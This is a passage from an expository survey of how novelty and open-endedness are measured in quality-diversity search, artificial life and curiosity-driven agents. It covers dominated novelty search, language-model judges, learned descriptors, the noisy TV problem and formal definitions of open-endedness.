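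*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Faldor and colleagues, 2025) removes both the cells and the distance threshold. The algorithm scores each solution by its average distance to the k nearest solutions that are better than it, and keeps the N highest scorers. A solution with nothing better than it gets an infinite score and always stays. Suppose k is 1, N is 2, and three candidates sit at positions 0, 1 and 6 with qualities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The best one stays automatically. The middle one is 1 away from the nearest better solution and the worst is 5 away, so the algorithm keeps the worst and drops the middle one.

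This search method beat MAP-Elites with a simulated two-legged walker and with a four-legged robot among obstacles, where many grid cells are impossible to reach. On open ground, where the grid fits the space, the two methods did about equally well. To compare the methods, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues had to place every method's solutions on a separate fixed grid and compute coverage and QD-score there, so the scores still had the ceiling that they had removed from the search. In later experiments by Calamita and colleagues, the four-legged robot's coverage reached 0.9999 when the archive had room for 4,096 solutions. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) propose a continuous version of the QD-score that needs no cells, though it still depends on the chosen descriptors.

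Dominated novelty search keeps a fixed number of solutions, N, so it has to drop one for each one it adds. In Calamita and colleagues' runs with the four-legged robot, about 10% of new solutions entered the archive. That is roughly 256,000 solutions over 10,000 generations of 256 each, but the largest archive held only 4,096, so most of those admitted were later dropped. The search can cycle, as it can with any capped archive.

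Calamita and colleagues also tried factoring each solution's distance from a record of earlier ones into the search. The QD-score fell as they gave this distance more weight, and at full weight it was 61% to 79% of the unmodified algorithm's score. A high QD-score indicates a good spread of solutions at the time of measurement, but not that the search is still moving away from earlier ones.

### Letting a language model decide what is new

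*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) replaces the distance rule with a language model's judgement. The system recommends items from a fixed list, such as companies that Disney might buy. A selection rule picks an item, favouring those that look promising or differ from the ones already in the archive. A language model then writes a reason for recommending it, with three earlier recommendations as examples. The system uses embeddings to find the three closest entries in the archive, and a second language model decides whether the new recommendation is novel compared with them.

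If the judge calls a recommendation novel, it enters the archive with no check on quality. Otherwise it competes with its nearest neighbour. The judge sees the two in random order, without being told which is newer, and the better one stays. This avoids confusing novelty with improvement, as the QD-score does, because each addition to the archive records a judgement of novelty and each replacement records a judgement of quality. However, a novel but poor recommendation still gets in, as the solution of quality 0.1 did in the ten-cell example.

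In the Disney task, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing and GPT-5.6 judging, QD-Rec's archive held an average of 214 recommendations after 1,000 attempts. A simpler version, which picked companies at random and showed the writer no examples, ended with 85. Average quality was 2.91 out of 10 for the full system and 2.40 for the simpler one. Both versions used the same judge and admission rule, so the comparison supports the way QD-Rec chooses items and writes reasons, but it doesn't test whether the judge assesses novelty correctly.

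A second measurement gives some reason for doubt. Ishida and colleagues also flattened the embeddings of the recommendations to two dimensions and placed them on a grid of 625 cells. When the system recommended research papers to someone who studies open-endedness, it built an archive of about 730 entries, which filled only about 275 cells. The judge may have detected real differences that were lost in the flattening, or it may have been too lenient.

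QD-Rec's archive has no preset size, and Ishida and colleagues argue that the search is open-ended because the same item can be recommended for an unlimited number of reasons. In their runs, however, no final archive contained the same item twice. The selection rule gives no novelty bonus to an item already in the archive, so the system kept moving on to other items instead of finding new reasons for old ones. If this continued, the number of items available to recommend would limit the archive's size, much as the number of cells limits a grid.

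The reported diversity also depends heavily on the embedding. Ishida and colleagues measured diversity as the average difference between pairs of recommendations. When they repeated the Disney task with a different embedding model and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the writer, QD-Rec's diversity rose from about 0.32 to 0.52, although the method was essentially the same.

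## Who decides which differences between behaviours count?

Every novelty or diversity score needs a way to compare two behaviours, and somebody has to choose it. Lehman and Stanley scored their maze robots by where they stopped. Scoring the same robots by time spent turning left would have produced different novelty scores. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that we cannot avoid the choice by counting every property that two behaviours share.

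### The ugly duckling theorem

Suppose robots A and B stop in the north of a maze and robot C stops in the south. To compare them, we can treat each property as the group of robots that have it, then count the groups each pair shares. Three robots can form eight groups, including the empty group and the group of all three. A and B share two of these groups, {A, B} (the robots that stopped in the north) and {A, B, C}. A and C also share two, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, as do B and C. By this count, C is no more unusual than the others.

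The property "is robot A or stopped in the south" picks out the group {A, C}, and there is no logical reason to exclude that group, though it may look artificial. Any two of n things appear together in 2ⁿ⁻² groups, which is 256 for ten things. This result is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

C becomes the odd one out only if some properties count more than others. If stopping in the north counts ten times as much as any other property, A and B score 10 + 1 = 11, while the other two pairs still score 2.

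Adding entries to a descriptor doesn't remove the problem. A descriptor might have two yes-or-no entries, recording whether a robot touched a wall and whether it left the first room. A robot with two yeses differs from one with two noes in both entries, but from one with a single yes in only one. There are 16 possible yes-or-no functions of these two entries, such as "did exactly one of the two". If the descriptor includes all 16, any two robots that differed before now differ in exactly eight entries, so every new behaviour is equally far from every old one.

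Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) groups the theorem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" as green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, and logic alone gives no reason to expect later ones to be green rather than blue.

Under the theorem, some descriptors can still be better than others for a given purpose. Someone who wants a robot to get through a maze has a good reason to care where it stops. That reason comes from the person's goal, which counting properties cannot provide. A novelty score therefore means little unless researchers also report which descriptor they used and why.

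### A robot's end position

Researchers usually choose the descriptor by hand. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, use a simulated robot arm that plays air hockey to show what this can leave out. The arm pushes a puck across a table, and the hand-chosen descriptor is the puck's final position. A shot that goes straight into a corner and one that bounces off two walls into the same corner get the same descriptor, so the distance between them is zero and whichever comes second doesn't count as new.

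That is the right answer for someone who only wants the puck to reach many places. But if an obstacle later blocks the straight route, the robot will need the bouncing shot, which a search based on end positions may have discarded.

### Learning the descriptor from data

AURORA, a quality-diversity algorithm, learns its descriptor from recordings of the robot's behaviour. *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (2022) credits the first version to a 2019 paper by Antoine Cully, who used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising many numbers in a few. Grillotti and Cully used an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The first compresses a recording into a short list of numbers, ten by default, which serves as the descriptor. The second rebuilds the recording from that list, and training adjusts both networks to bring the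 result as close as possible to the original.

In the maze, the recording is a colour picture of 12,288 numbers, taken from above at the end of the run. For air hockey, it is the puck's position at 50 moments. AURORA alternates between searching with the current descriptor and retraining the autoencoder on everything in the archive. It retrains at growing intervals, after 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150 rounds of search and so on, because the archive changes fastest at the start.

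Grillotti and Cully compared AURORA with a version of the same algorithm that received the end positions directly, with 20 runs of each on three tasks. They divided the possible end positions into a grid of 1,600 cells. AURORA filled nearly as many cells as the hand-coded version, although nobody had programmed it to distinguish behaviours by end position.

Archives that looked about equally diverse by end position were clearly unequal by route or tilt. For each region where the puck could finish, Grillotti and Cully calculated how much of the table the routes to that region crossed, and AURORA's routes were more varied than the hand-coded version's. With a six-legged robot, AURORA also found a wider range of final tilts, as long as its descriptor had more than two numbers. In some runs the robot learned to roll onto its back.

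The hand-coded version found better solutions in air hockey, where quality meant using little energy. In other tasks, though, *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reports very little loss of performance when AURORA replaced MAP-Elites and its predefined descriptor. Adding AURORA's learned descriptor to a stronger variant of MAP-Elites helped a simulated four-legged robot adapt to changes in gravity.

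People still make choices in AURORA, but at an earlier stage, when they decide what to record and where to put the camera. Training an autoencoder on pictures also favours whatever changes many pixels, because reproducing those changes does most to reduce the error in the rebuilt picture. A small warning light on the robot would probably have little effect on the descriptor, even if the purpose of the behaviour was to switch it on.

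### Scores before and after retraining

Each time AURORA retrains its autoencoder, the descriptors of all the stored behaviours change, and the distances between them may stretch. A robot that scored 0.8 for novelty in round 50 may therefore have been more unusual than one that scored 1.6 in round 120. A rising novelty curve could come entirely from such stretching.

Grillotti and Cully found a clear case of this dependence in the maze. With a descriptor of two numbers, some robots that had stopped close together got descriptors far apart, although the picture contained no relevant information besides the robot's position. When they trained a fresh autoencoder on the same archive, the descriptors matched the real positions much better, so the distances between the same behaviours changed. Grillotti and Cully suspect that two numbers left the first autoencoder too little room to reorganise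 its map as the search reached new places.

AURORA recomputes every stored descriptor after retraining, so comparisons within the archive use the same scale at any one time. It also adjusts the distance that a behaviour must keep from its neighbours:

new threshold = old threshold × (1 + K × (archive size − target size))

Here K sets how strongly the threshold reacts. If K is 0.00001, the target is 10,000 behaviours and the archive holds 12,000, the threshold rises by 2%. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) describes the next step, in which the algorithm removes every solution from the archive and tries to add it back using the new descriptors. Some solutions may now be too close to others to be readmitted. The search can rediscover them later and count them as new.

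A researcher could get comparable scores by keeping all the raw recordings and rescoring them with the final autoencoder. But that autoencoder would have been trained on behaviours from late in the run too, so the scores would measure how unusual an early behaviour looks in hindsight, which may differ from how new it was at the time.

### Similarity according to a foundation model

In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) compare behaviours using a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data for many uses. They do so because they doubt that an autoencoder trained only on images from one kind of simulation will match human judgements. Their system, ASAL, searches for interesting artificial-life simulations using CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet. CLIP turns each picture into an embedding.

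To score a simulation for open-endedness, ASAL takes snapshots as it runs and compares each one with all the earlier ones:

score = average over T of the highest similarity between z(T) and any earlier z(T′)

Here z(T) is the embedding of the snapshot at time T. Lower scores indicate more novelty. Suppose a run has four snapshots. The second has a similarity of 0.90 to the first. The third has a similarity of at most 0.80 to any earlier snapshot, and the fourth has a maximum of 0.95 because the simulation has nearly returned to its starting picture. The score is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3, or about 0.88. This measure is close to an archive novelty score with one nearest neighbour, averaged over the run.

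Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 "life-like" cellular automata. These are grids of live and dead cells, in which the number of live neighbours, from zero to eight, decides whether a dead cell comes alive and whether a live one survives. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2¹⁸ possible sets of rules. Conway's Game of Life, famous for the variety of its patterns, came in the top 5%. This somewhat supports the score, but the top 5% contains about 13,000 automata. The highest-scoring automata produced patterns that neither settled down nor exploded.

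Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the choice of model matters. They searched for varied sets of simulated flocks and of simulations in Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life. They ran the search with CLIP, with DINOv2, which is trained on images alone, and with raw pixels. CLIP's sets looked slightly better than DINOv2's, and both looked much better than those found with pixels. They concluded that the choice between foundation models does not seem to matter much. The evidence is thin because they judged the sets by eye and did not repeat the comparison for the open-endedness score.

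Another of their comparisons is partly circular. They plotted how three automata moved through CLIP's embedding space over time. The one found by searching in that space moved further than the Game of Life, while the one found by searching in pixel space converged. An automaton selected for novelty according to CLIP should look novel on a plot made with CLIP. Plotting the same automata with DINOv2 would have been a better test.

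ASAL's snapshots can also give different behaviours the same descriptor. In a still picture, a cluster of particles spinning clockwise may look exactly like one spinning anticlockwise. Kumar and colleagues suggest using models that process video, which could distinguish such cases.

### A language model's sense of what is interesting

Embeddings measure how similar behaviours are, but a behaviour can be very different from others and still be dull. Some systems therefore use a language model to decide what is worth doing next. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) partly takes this approach by extending ASAL with targets from Gemma-3, a model that accepts images and text.

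OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to choose training tasks for an agent. It first estimates how quickly the agent's success rate on each task is changing, which filters out tasks that are already easy or still impossible. This filter alone would leave many trivial variations, such as collecting three pieces of wood, then four, once the agent can collect two. OMNI therefore gives the language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and uses it to pick which of the others would be interesting. In Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks chosen by learning progress alone. However, the researchers had put the dull repeats into the task list themselves, so the result mainly shows that the model's judgments of what was dull matched theirs.

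OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system by Maxence Faldor and colleagues, generates its own tasks instead of using a fixed list. A language model reads some tasks from an archive and describes a new one. A model then writes code for a simulated world where a robot can attempt it. The system compares the new task with similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. The robot trains on the tasks that pass. In the researchers' comparison, the full system produced a wider range of tasks than a version without the archive.

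Herbie Bradley and colleagues took a more limited approach in 2023 with QDAIF (Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback), which applies MAP-Elites to creative writing. The researcher chooses which differences count, such as whether a story ends happily or tragically, whereas OMNI uses a model to make that choice. A language model then writes variations on stored texts, rates their quality and places them on the chosen scale. QDAIF filled more of the grid with good texts than methods that didn't search for diversity.

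When a language model decides which differences count, its choices may be narrower than they appear in any single run. In *Cultural Alien Sampler*, Artiles, Yakura and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o suggest concepts for an art-making agent and gave it feedback on how novel the earlier results had been. On average, 59.0% of the concepts in a run also appeared in its other runs. A system can therefore keep producing results that differ from its earlier ones within a run, yet repeat much of what it produces in other runs.

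### Style counted as substance

Artiles and colleagues scored each picture by averaging two novelty values, one for the picture and one for the text prompt that produced it. Each value was 1 minus the highest similarity to anything earlier in the run. If the agent paints an old idea in a new style, the prompt might have a similarity of 0.90 and the picture 0.50, for a score of (0.10 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.30. A new idea in the usual style might have similarities of 0.50 for the prompt and 0.90 for the picture, which gives the same score.

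A biologist looking at simulated organisms probably wouldn't consider a change of colour an important invention, though a painter may consider a new style one. When Kumar and colleagues arranged their Lenia organisms by CLIP similarity, the organisms were grouped by colour and shape, so a recoloured organism could score as new even if it moved and grew exactly as before.

The choice of measure can also change which system appears more exploratory, even when the embedding stays the same. Artiles and colleagues ran their agent for 200 generations with different ways of choosing concepts and embedded the prompts. When GPT-4o chose the concepts, the prompts got slightly further from the starting point than with random choice (1.28 compared with 1.25), but 72% of generations returned close to an earlier point, compared with 48% for random choice. In a separate test, people rated the images from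 random choice as less original. The distance and return measurements used the same embedding as the prompt half of the novelty score that had guided the agent.

Changing the embedding itself may matter just as much. The jump in diversity that Ishida and colleagues measured with another embedding can't settle this, because they had also changed the language model that wrote the recommendations. A cleaner test would score the same outputs with several embeddings. Different scores would matter little if the systems kept the same ranking, but if the ranking changed, a claim that one system was more inventive than another would depend on the choice of embedding.

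### Can a fixed measure keep recognising new things?

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that even a well-chosen measure will eventually fail. Any measure depends on a model of what the system can do, and an open-ended system will sooner or later do something outside that model.

Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, explains the argument with three levels of novelty that Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues had proposed. Variation is a new instance of a known kind. Innovation adds a new kind of thing or behaviour, so the model has to change. Transformation requires new concepts for describing kinds. On this definition, a system that produces only variation explores a space fixed from the start and isn't open-ended.

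Cully and colleagues' map sorts a six-legged robot's gaits by the share of time each leg touches the ground, so it registers slight variations in how the robot walks. If the robot learned to move by rocking on its back, all six values would be zero, and every way of rocking would fall into the same cell. To tell them apart, somebody would have to notice the new kind of movement and design a descriptor for it.

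The formula for ASAL's open-endedness score implies a similar limit. As with any bounded descriptor, only a finite number of CLIP embeddings can all differ from one another by at least a given amount. If a simulation ran forever, nearly every snapshot would eventually be very close to some earlier one. The score would then approach 1, the same as for a frozen picture, however much new behaviour the simulation produced.

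Stepney and Hickinbotham's evidence comes from eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of symbols act as small programs and copy one another. Parasites evolved that exploited the copying, and the other strings evolved defences. According to Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, the analysis started with generic measures of evolutionary activity and then moved to measures built for particular innovations in Stringmol. Stepney and Hickinbotham conclude that analysing any open-ended system will require this sequence. Their case is strong for explaining what a system has invented but weaker for detecting that something new has happened, since a generic measure might still register a change without identifying what it is.

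Recording everything about a behaviour brings back the ugly duckling problem, because a complete record doesn't show which of its countless differences matter. A narrow descriptor can pick out the differences known to be important today, but it may leave out ones that matter later.

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues explicitly disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham. They argue that an outside observer can measure open-endedness by learning from the system's past artifacts and trying to predict later ones. The observer can revise its model as the system changes, which answers the objection that every measure must keep using its first model.

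Part of the observer must stay fixed, however. Hughes and colleagues require the rule for scoring prediction errors to be set in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's artifacts, make up its own and call the system open-ended because of those. They also say that the observer's interests enter the definition through this rule. If the rule counts only errors about where a robot stops, the observer can keep learning about end positions indefinitely without ever registering that the robot has started rocking on its back. A learning observer can keep up with new patterns, but whoever chooses the error rule still decides which differences count.

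*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) makes usefulness the criterion instead. Its definition depends on whether an agent must keep acquiring information, at a rate that doesn't fall towards zero, to go on improving its performance. Unlimited rewards or an infinite choice of actions are not enough. This is a reasonable way to weight differences in a game with a score, but in art or artificial life, somebody would first have to decide what to reward.

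## How can novelty be told apart from noise?

Television static would score high on a novelty measure that compares pixels, even though the television isn't inventing anything. On a screen of 10,000 black or white pixels, any two frames of static differ in about 5,000 of them, so the score would stay high for as long as the static continued.

Mistaking noise for novelty is called the noisy TV problem, and it is best known in agents that learn by exploring. Many such agents are rewarded whenever they fail to predict what happens next, which encourages them to seek unfamiliar places. Because static is never predictable, an agent that finds a television showing it can stay there and collect rewards forever. Jürgen Schmidhuber described the problem in 1991. Yuri Burda and colleagues, who wrote *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), popularised the television example that year.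 In a grid-world experiment in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), an agent rewarded for prediction errors visited far fewer places when it had an action that filled about half of its view with random values.

The trap exists because an observer can fail to predict something for two reasons. The observer may not know enough yet, which more data can fix (epistemic uncertainty), or the thing may be random (aleatoric uncertainty). Someone who has learned that each pixel of static is black half the time has nothing more to learn about it, but still can't predict the next frame.

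### Two conditions

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in a way that is meant to exclude static. An observer studies a system's first t artifacts and then predicts a later one, number T. A rule chosen in advance compares the prediction with the real artifact and gives a loss, ℓ(t,T), which is higher for worse predictions. E[ℓ(t,T)] is the average loss over many runs of the same system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

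Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]

Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]

In the novelty condition, the observer stops learning at time t, and every later artifact must eventually be followed by one that is harder for the observer to predict. In the learnability condition, the artifact stays the same, and the observer must predict it better after seeing more of the artifacts that came before it.

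The loss ℓ(t,T) = T − t satisfies both. An observer who has seen three artifacts has a loss of 5 on the eighth and 7 on the tenth. After seeing three more, the observer has a loss of only 4 on the tenth.

Static fails on novelty because later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The observer may have learned something at the start, while working out the odds, but after that each pixel takes one bit to specify, so every frame has a loss of 10,000 bits.

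Now suppose somebody keeps switching the television to a random channel unrelated to the previous ones, and each channel is stranger than the last. The loss on channel T might then equal T, no matter how many channels the observer has seen. This system is novel but not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones.

| | Seen 3, predicting the 8th | Seen 3, predicting the 10th | Seen 6, predicting the 10th | Novel? | Learnable? |
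|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ = T − t | 5 | 7 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Static, odds known | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No | No longer |
| Unrelated, ever stranger channels | 8 | 10 | 10 | Yes | No |

If the channels came at random from one fixed pool, without getting stranger, the system would fail on novelty too.

The definition doesn't exclude every kind of noise. Suppose that a marker moves one step left or right on each toss of a coin, and an observer has to predict its position. The best guess is the marker's last observed position, and the average squared error of that guess is the number of tosses since then, T − t. The marker therefore meets both conditions, although its path is only accumulated noise and the observer never learns anything about which way it will move next. If the artifacts were the individual moves instead of the positions, every prediction would have the same average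 loss and the system would fail on novelty. Whether the definition excludes noise can therefore depend on what someone chooses to call an artifact.

### Open-ended for whom, and for how long?

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the observer's role with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs unpredictable but couldn't learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them without being surprised. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and learnable, so the system is open-ended only for the student.

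The paper's first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The artifacts are the successive versions of the program during training. These versions made winning moves that professionals would rarely have chosen. People played better against the program after studying it, but training kept producing versions that could beat people who had learned from earlier ones. AlphaGo therefore counts as open-ended when the observers are expert players. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy, and predicted each version's results against its own play, would never find a version novel. An average player would be surprised earlier in training but would eventually be unable to learn from the program's play.

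Hughes and colleagues call AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, only finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about one month of training. Until then, an observer trying to predict what AdA can do would keep seeing new abilities, and the training method picks tasks in an order that makes their growth possible to follow. The novelty then starts to level off because the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network are limited. AlphaGo must also have a horizon, since a program that reached the best possible Go strategy would have nothing left to discover, but they don't estimate it.

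Hughes and colleagues reached these verdicts informally, by reasoning from published results about how the systems performed. Nobody recorded an observer's predictions and computed the losses.

The horizon can also depend on the observer. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty will find them novel and learnable until they run out of memory. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, so having read more articles no longer helps.

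### A simpler definition

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) give a less demanding definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce something that the observer will regard as new. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct things, because another new one always follows.

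An easily satisfied observer would call some trivial processes open-ended. In one, an agent's goal is to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on. In another, a robot whose top speed is 10 kilometres per hour must travel at 9, then 9.9, then 9.99. Static would also count as open-ended if the observer treated every different picture as new. Sigaud and colleagues suggest demanding observers who accept only substantial novelty, or requiring new kinds of goal as well as new goals, but they concede that the kinds can also differ trivially.

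Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, counting fails on novelty once the observer has worked out the rule, because every later number is then perfectly predictable. But the definition may be too strict in other cases. If a composer's later pieces were all original and all equally hard to predict from the first ten, an observer who had heard only those ten would find no later piece harder to predict than the eleventh, so the composer would also fail on novelty. Sigaud and colleagues' definition would count the composer as open-ended.

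### Compression progress

The conditions above describe a system's whole future, while an older idea gives a score for a single moment. Schmidhuber (2008) argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* that data are interesting to an observer while the observer is learning to compress them, or store them in fewer bits. Interestingness is then the rate at which the stored description shrinks.

A million random digits take about 3.3 million bits to store, and studying them can't reduce that, so they are never interesting in this sense. A million zeros are also uninteresting, because the observer can already store them in a few bits. The first million digits of pi initially look random, but an observer who discovers what they are can replace them with a short program of perhaps a few thousand bits. That is large progress, but afterwards the digits are no longer interesting because there is little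 left to compress.

This score also handles the marker moved by coin tosses, giving it no reward because every move takes one bit to store and the observer never finds a way to use fewer.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards for novelty and prediction error are prone to "noise-staring", whereas rewards for learning progress are not. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) built an agent that is rewarded for learning progress. One neural network predicts what the agent will see next, and a second estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of the old error minus the logarithm of the new one. If the error at a doorway falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the reward is about 1.4. For static made of zeros and ones, the best guess is 0.5 for every pixel. The average squared error is then 0.25 before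 and after the update, so the reward is zero.

Hou and colleagues tested this agent in a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the car visited. In a second version, the agent had an extra control that replaced its view with random numbers.

| What the agent gets a reward for | Regions visited without noise | Regions visited with noise |
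|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Mismatch with a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage to noise, but several other methods explored more when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is weak evidence, because there were only five runs and the learning-progress results varied by about 15 percentage points. The reward based on a fixed random network is the same kind of score that Salehi and colleagues used to replace a novelty archive, so their remedy for forgetting doesn't also solve the problem of noise. Subtracting an estimate of the noise worked almost perfectly in the 2021 grid-world experiment, but that method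 lost more than half of its coverage here, so a filter that works on one kind of noise may not work on another.

*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) applies a similar reward to making pictures. One model makes a picture, a second trains on it briefly, and the reward is the fall in the second model's loss. For example, the loss might fall from 1.0 to 0.9 on a familiar picture, from 9.0 to 8.8 on static, and from 6.0 to 2.0 on an unfamiliar picture with a clear pattern. The training has to be brief because a large enough network could eventually memorise even static.

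### Does past progress predict future progress?

An observer can measure compression progress only after learning, but a self-improving system has to decide beforehand which problems to work on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether progress so far can guide that decision.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber join everything the system already knows and a new object into one long string of bits. For any time limit, there is a shortest program that outputs this string within the limit. As the limit rises, the length of the shortest program stays level until a shorter one can finish in time, and then it drops. Each drop is a discovery about the string, and they calculate how likely another drop is, given the drops so far.

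That probability depends on which strings the world is likely to contain, so they compare three assumptions. One treats strings as the product of random typing. Another assumes that someone types programs at random and that the strings are the programs' outputs, which makes strings with hidden patterns more common. Under both, the chance of another drop is roughly

2^(−s)

where s is the stagnation length, the gap since the last drop. If s is 10, the chance is about one in a thousand, although the formula leaves out a correction that depends on the string's length and can be large when s is small. The random-program assumption is more optimistic about how much is left to find. If the best description so far is 21 bits above the point the search has reached, another drop is about 20 times as likely as under random typing, and the expected progress is about 105 times as large. The remaining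 assumption also penalises programs that take long to run, and it makes further drops almost impossible, since any better description would probably have turned up already.

The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter in this theory. Many existing systems choose the task with the largest recent gain, whereas Herrmann and Schmidhuber's result favours the task that improved most recently, even if the gain was small.

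The stagnation length in the formula is not a number of seconds. Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure it on a scale set by the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it halts, and these times quickly exceed anything a physical computer could manage. They therefore checked the result by running every short program in three very simple systems, each of which can in principle carry out any computation:

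- 2-Tag systems repeatedly remove two symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. They ran about 120 million of these.
- Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each on or off, according to the state of each cell and its two neighbours. They ran about 34 million starting rows.
- Brainfuck is a programming language with eight one-character commands, of which they used seven. They ran about 2.3 billion programs.

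Each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. When several programs gave the same output, Herrmann and Schmidhuber recorded how the shortest program got shorter as the allowed running time increased. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average.

Some of this decline was probably built in, because the short programs and fixed time limit restricted how much each output could be improved. The result also concerns repeated improvements to one object, so it applies only by analogy to a system that keeps making new ones. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect that for richer subjects, such as living things or the weather, a long record of discoveries would predict the future better than the date of the latest one. A long stall is therefore a reason to expect little further progress, but it doesn't prove that none is possible.

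### What a finite run can show

No finite run can confirm that a system meets either condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition, novelty or learnability. A run can't confirm novelty because the surprises may stop after it ends, and it can't refute novelty because a bigger surprise may still come. However, a single clear case in which more history made predictions worse would refute learnability.

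Restricting the definition to a time horizon doesn't fully solve the problem. The novelty condition requires every artifact to be followed by a harder one, but nothing follows the last artifact before the horizon. No system is finitely open-ended if the definition is read literally, so anyone applying it has to relax it near the end of the run.

Sigaud and colleagues admit that their definition would also require waiting forever. They suggest counting new goals over time and extrapolating the curve. The process is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even as slowly as a logarithm, but not if it approaches a ceiling. Slow growth is hard to tell from a ceiling, though. A system on a logarithmic curve that has found 100 goals after 10 hours and 200 after 100 hours will have found 300 after 1,000 hours, but it will find only about four more in the next 100 hours, so it might look the same as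 a system that is about to stop for good.

The learnability condition is also very strict, because a single artifact that teaches the observer nothing violates it. Hughes and colleagues offer a weaker version in which extra history may fail to help, as long as the probability of this stays below a small number δ, such as 0.05, or one case in twenty. Estimating the averages is still difficult because it requires running the same system many times, and large training runs are expensive to repeat.

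Different observers will also judge the same system differently. Hughes and colleagues reply that a judgment is objective once the observer is specified, much as a speed is objective once its reference frame is specified. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weights every possible program by its length. No computer can carry out that method exactly, and agreement could take a very long time, so this does little to settle disagreements today.

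An artifact too complex for an observer to understand looks just like noise to that observer. A well-encrypted library, for example, is as unpredictable as static to anyone without the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) addresses this by measuring how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, separately from how much looks random to that observer. The measure still depends on the observer, but it makes that dependence explicit. If an observer fails to learn from a system, the system may be producing noise or may be too advanced for that observer. If a stronger observer succeeds, that rules out pure noise, but if it also fails, both explanations remain possible.

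Hughes and colleagues accept that a system would stop being open-ended for people if they could no longer understand its artifacts. Their definition would not distinguish an AI system that had become too advanced for people to understand from one that had begun to produce nonsense.

Learning from a system also doesn't guarantee learning anything useful. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* makes this objection with a problem like a row of slot machines. Suppose there are eight machines, and each always pays its own fixed amount, a number with endlessly many decimal places. One pull reveals an infinite amount of information, but identifying the best machine takes at most three bits because there are only eight. An observer could keep learning digits forever without making a better choice.

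### Attempts to compute it

Hughes and colleagues suggest several ways to measure a real system. People could rate how novel and learnable its artifacts are, a language model could do the rating, or a program could learn to predict the artifacts as they appear. Attempts so far have been partial.

Kumar and colleagues cite the definition to support the open-endedness score in ASAL, their search for artificial-life simulations. The score covers only the novelty half of the definition. CLIP, the image model used as the observer, doesn't change during a run, so it can't learn from earlier snapshots, and the score doesn't test whether a longer history would help. The score may still be low for static, because CLIP probably gives similar embeddings to all pictures of random dots. If so, this depends on what CLIP learned before the run and may not hold for less familiar kinds of noise.

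*ROTATE* (2025) comes closer. It describes a method for training an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in a foraging game and in five kitchens from the video game Overcooked. Each round, the system creates a new teammate that the agent cooperates poorly with, and the agent then trains with all the teammates so far. The teammates are the artifacts and the agent is the observer. The loss is the agent's regret, meaning how many more points the teammate would have earned with an ideal partner.

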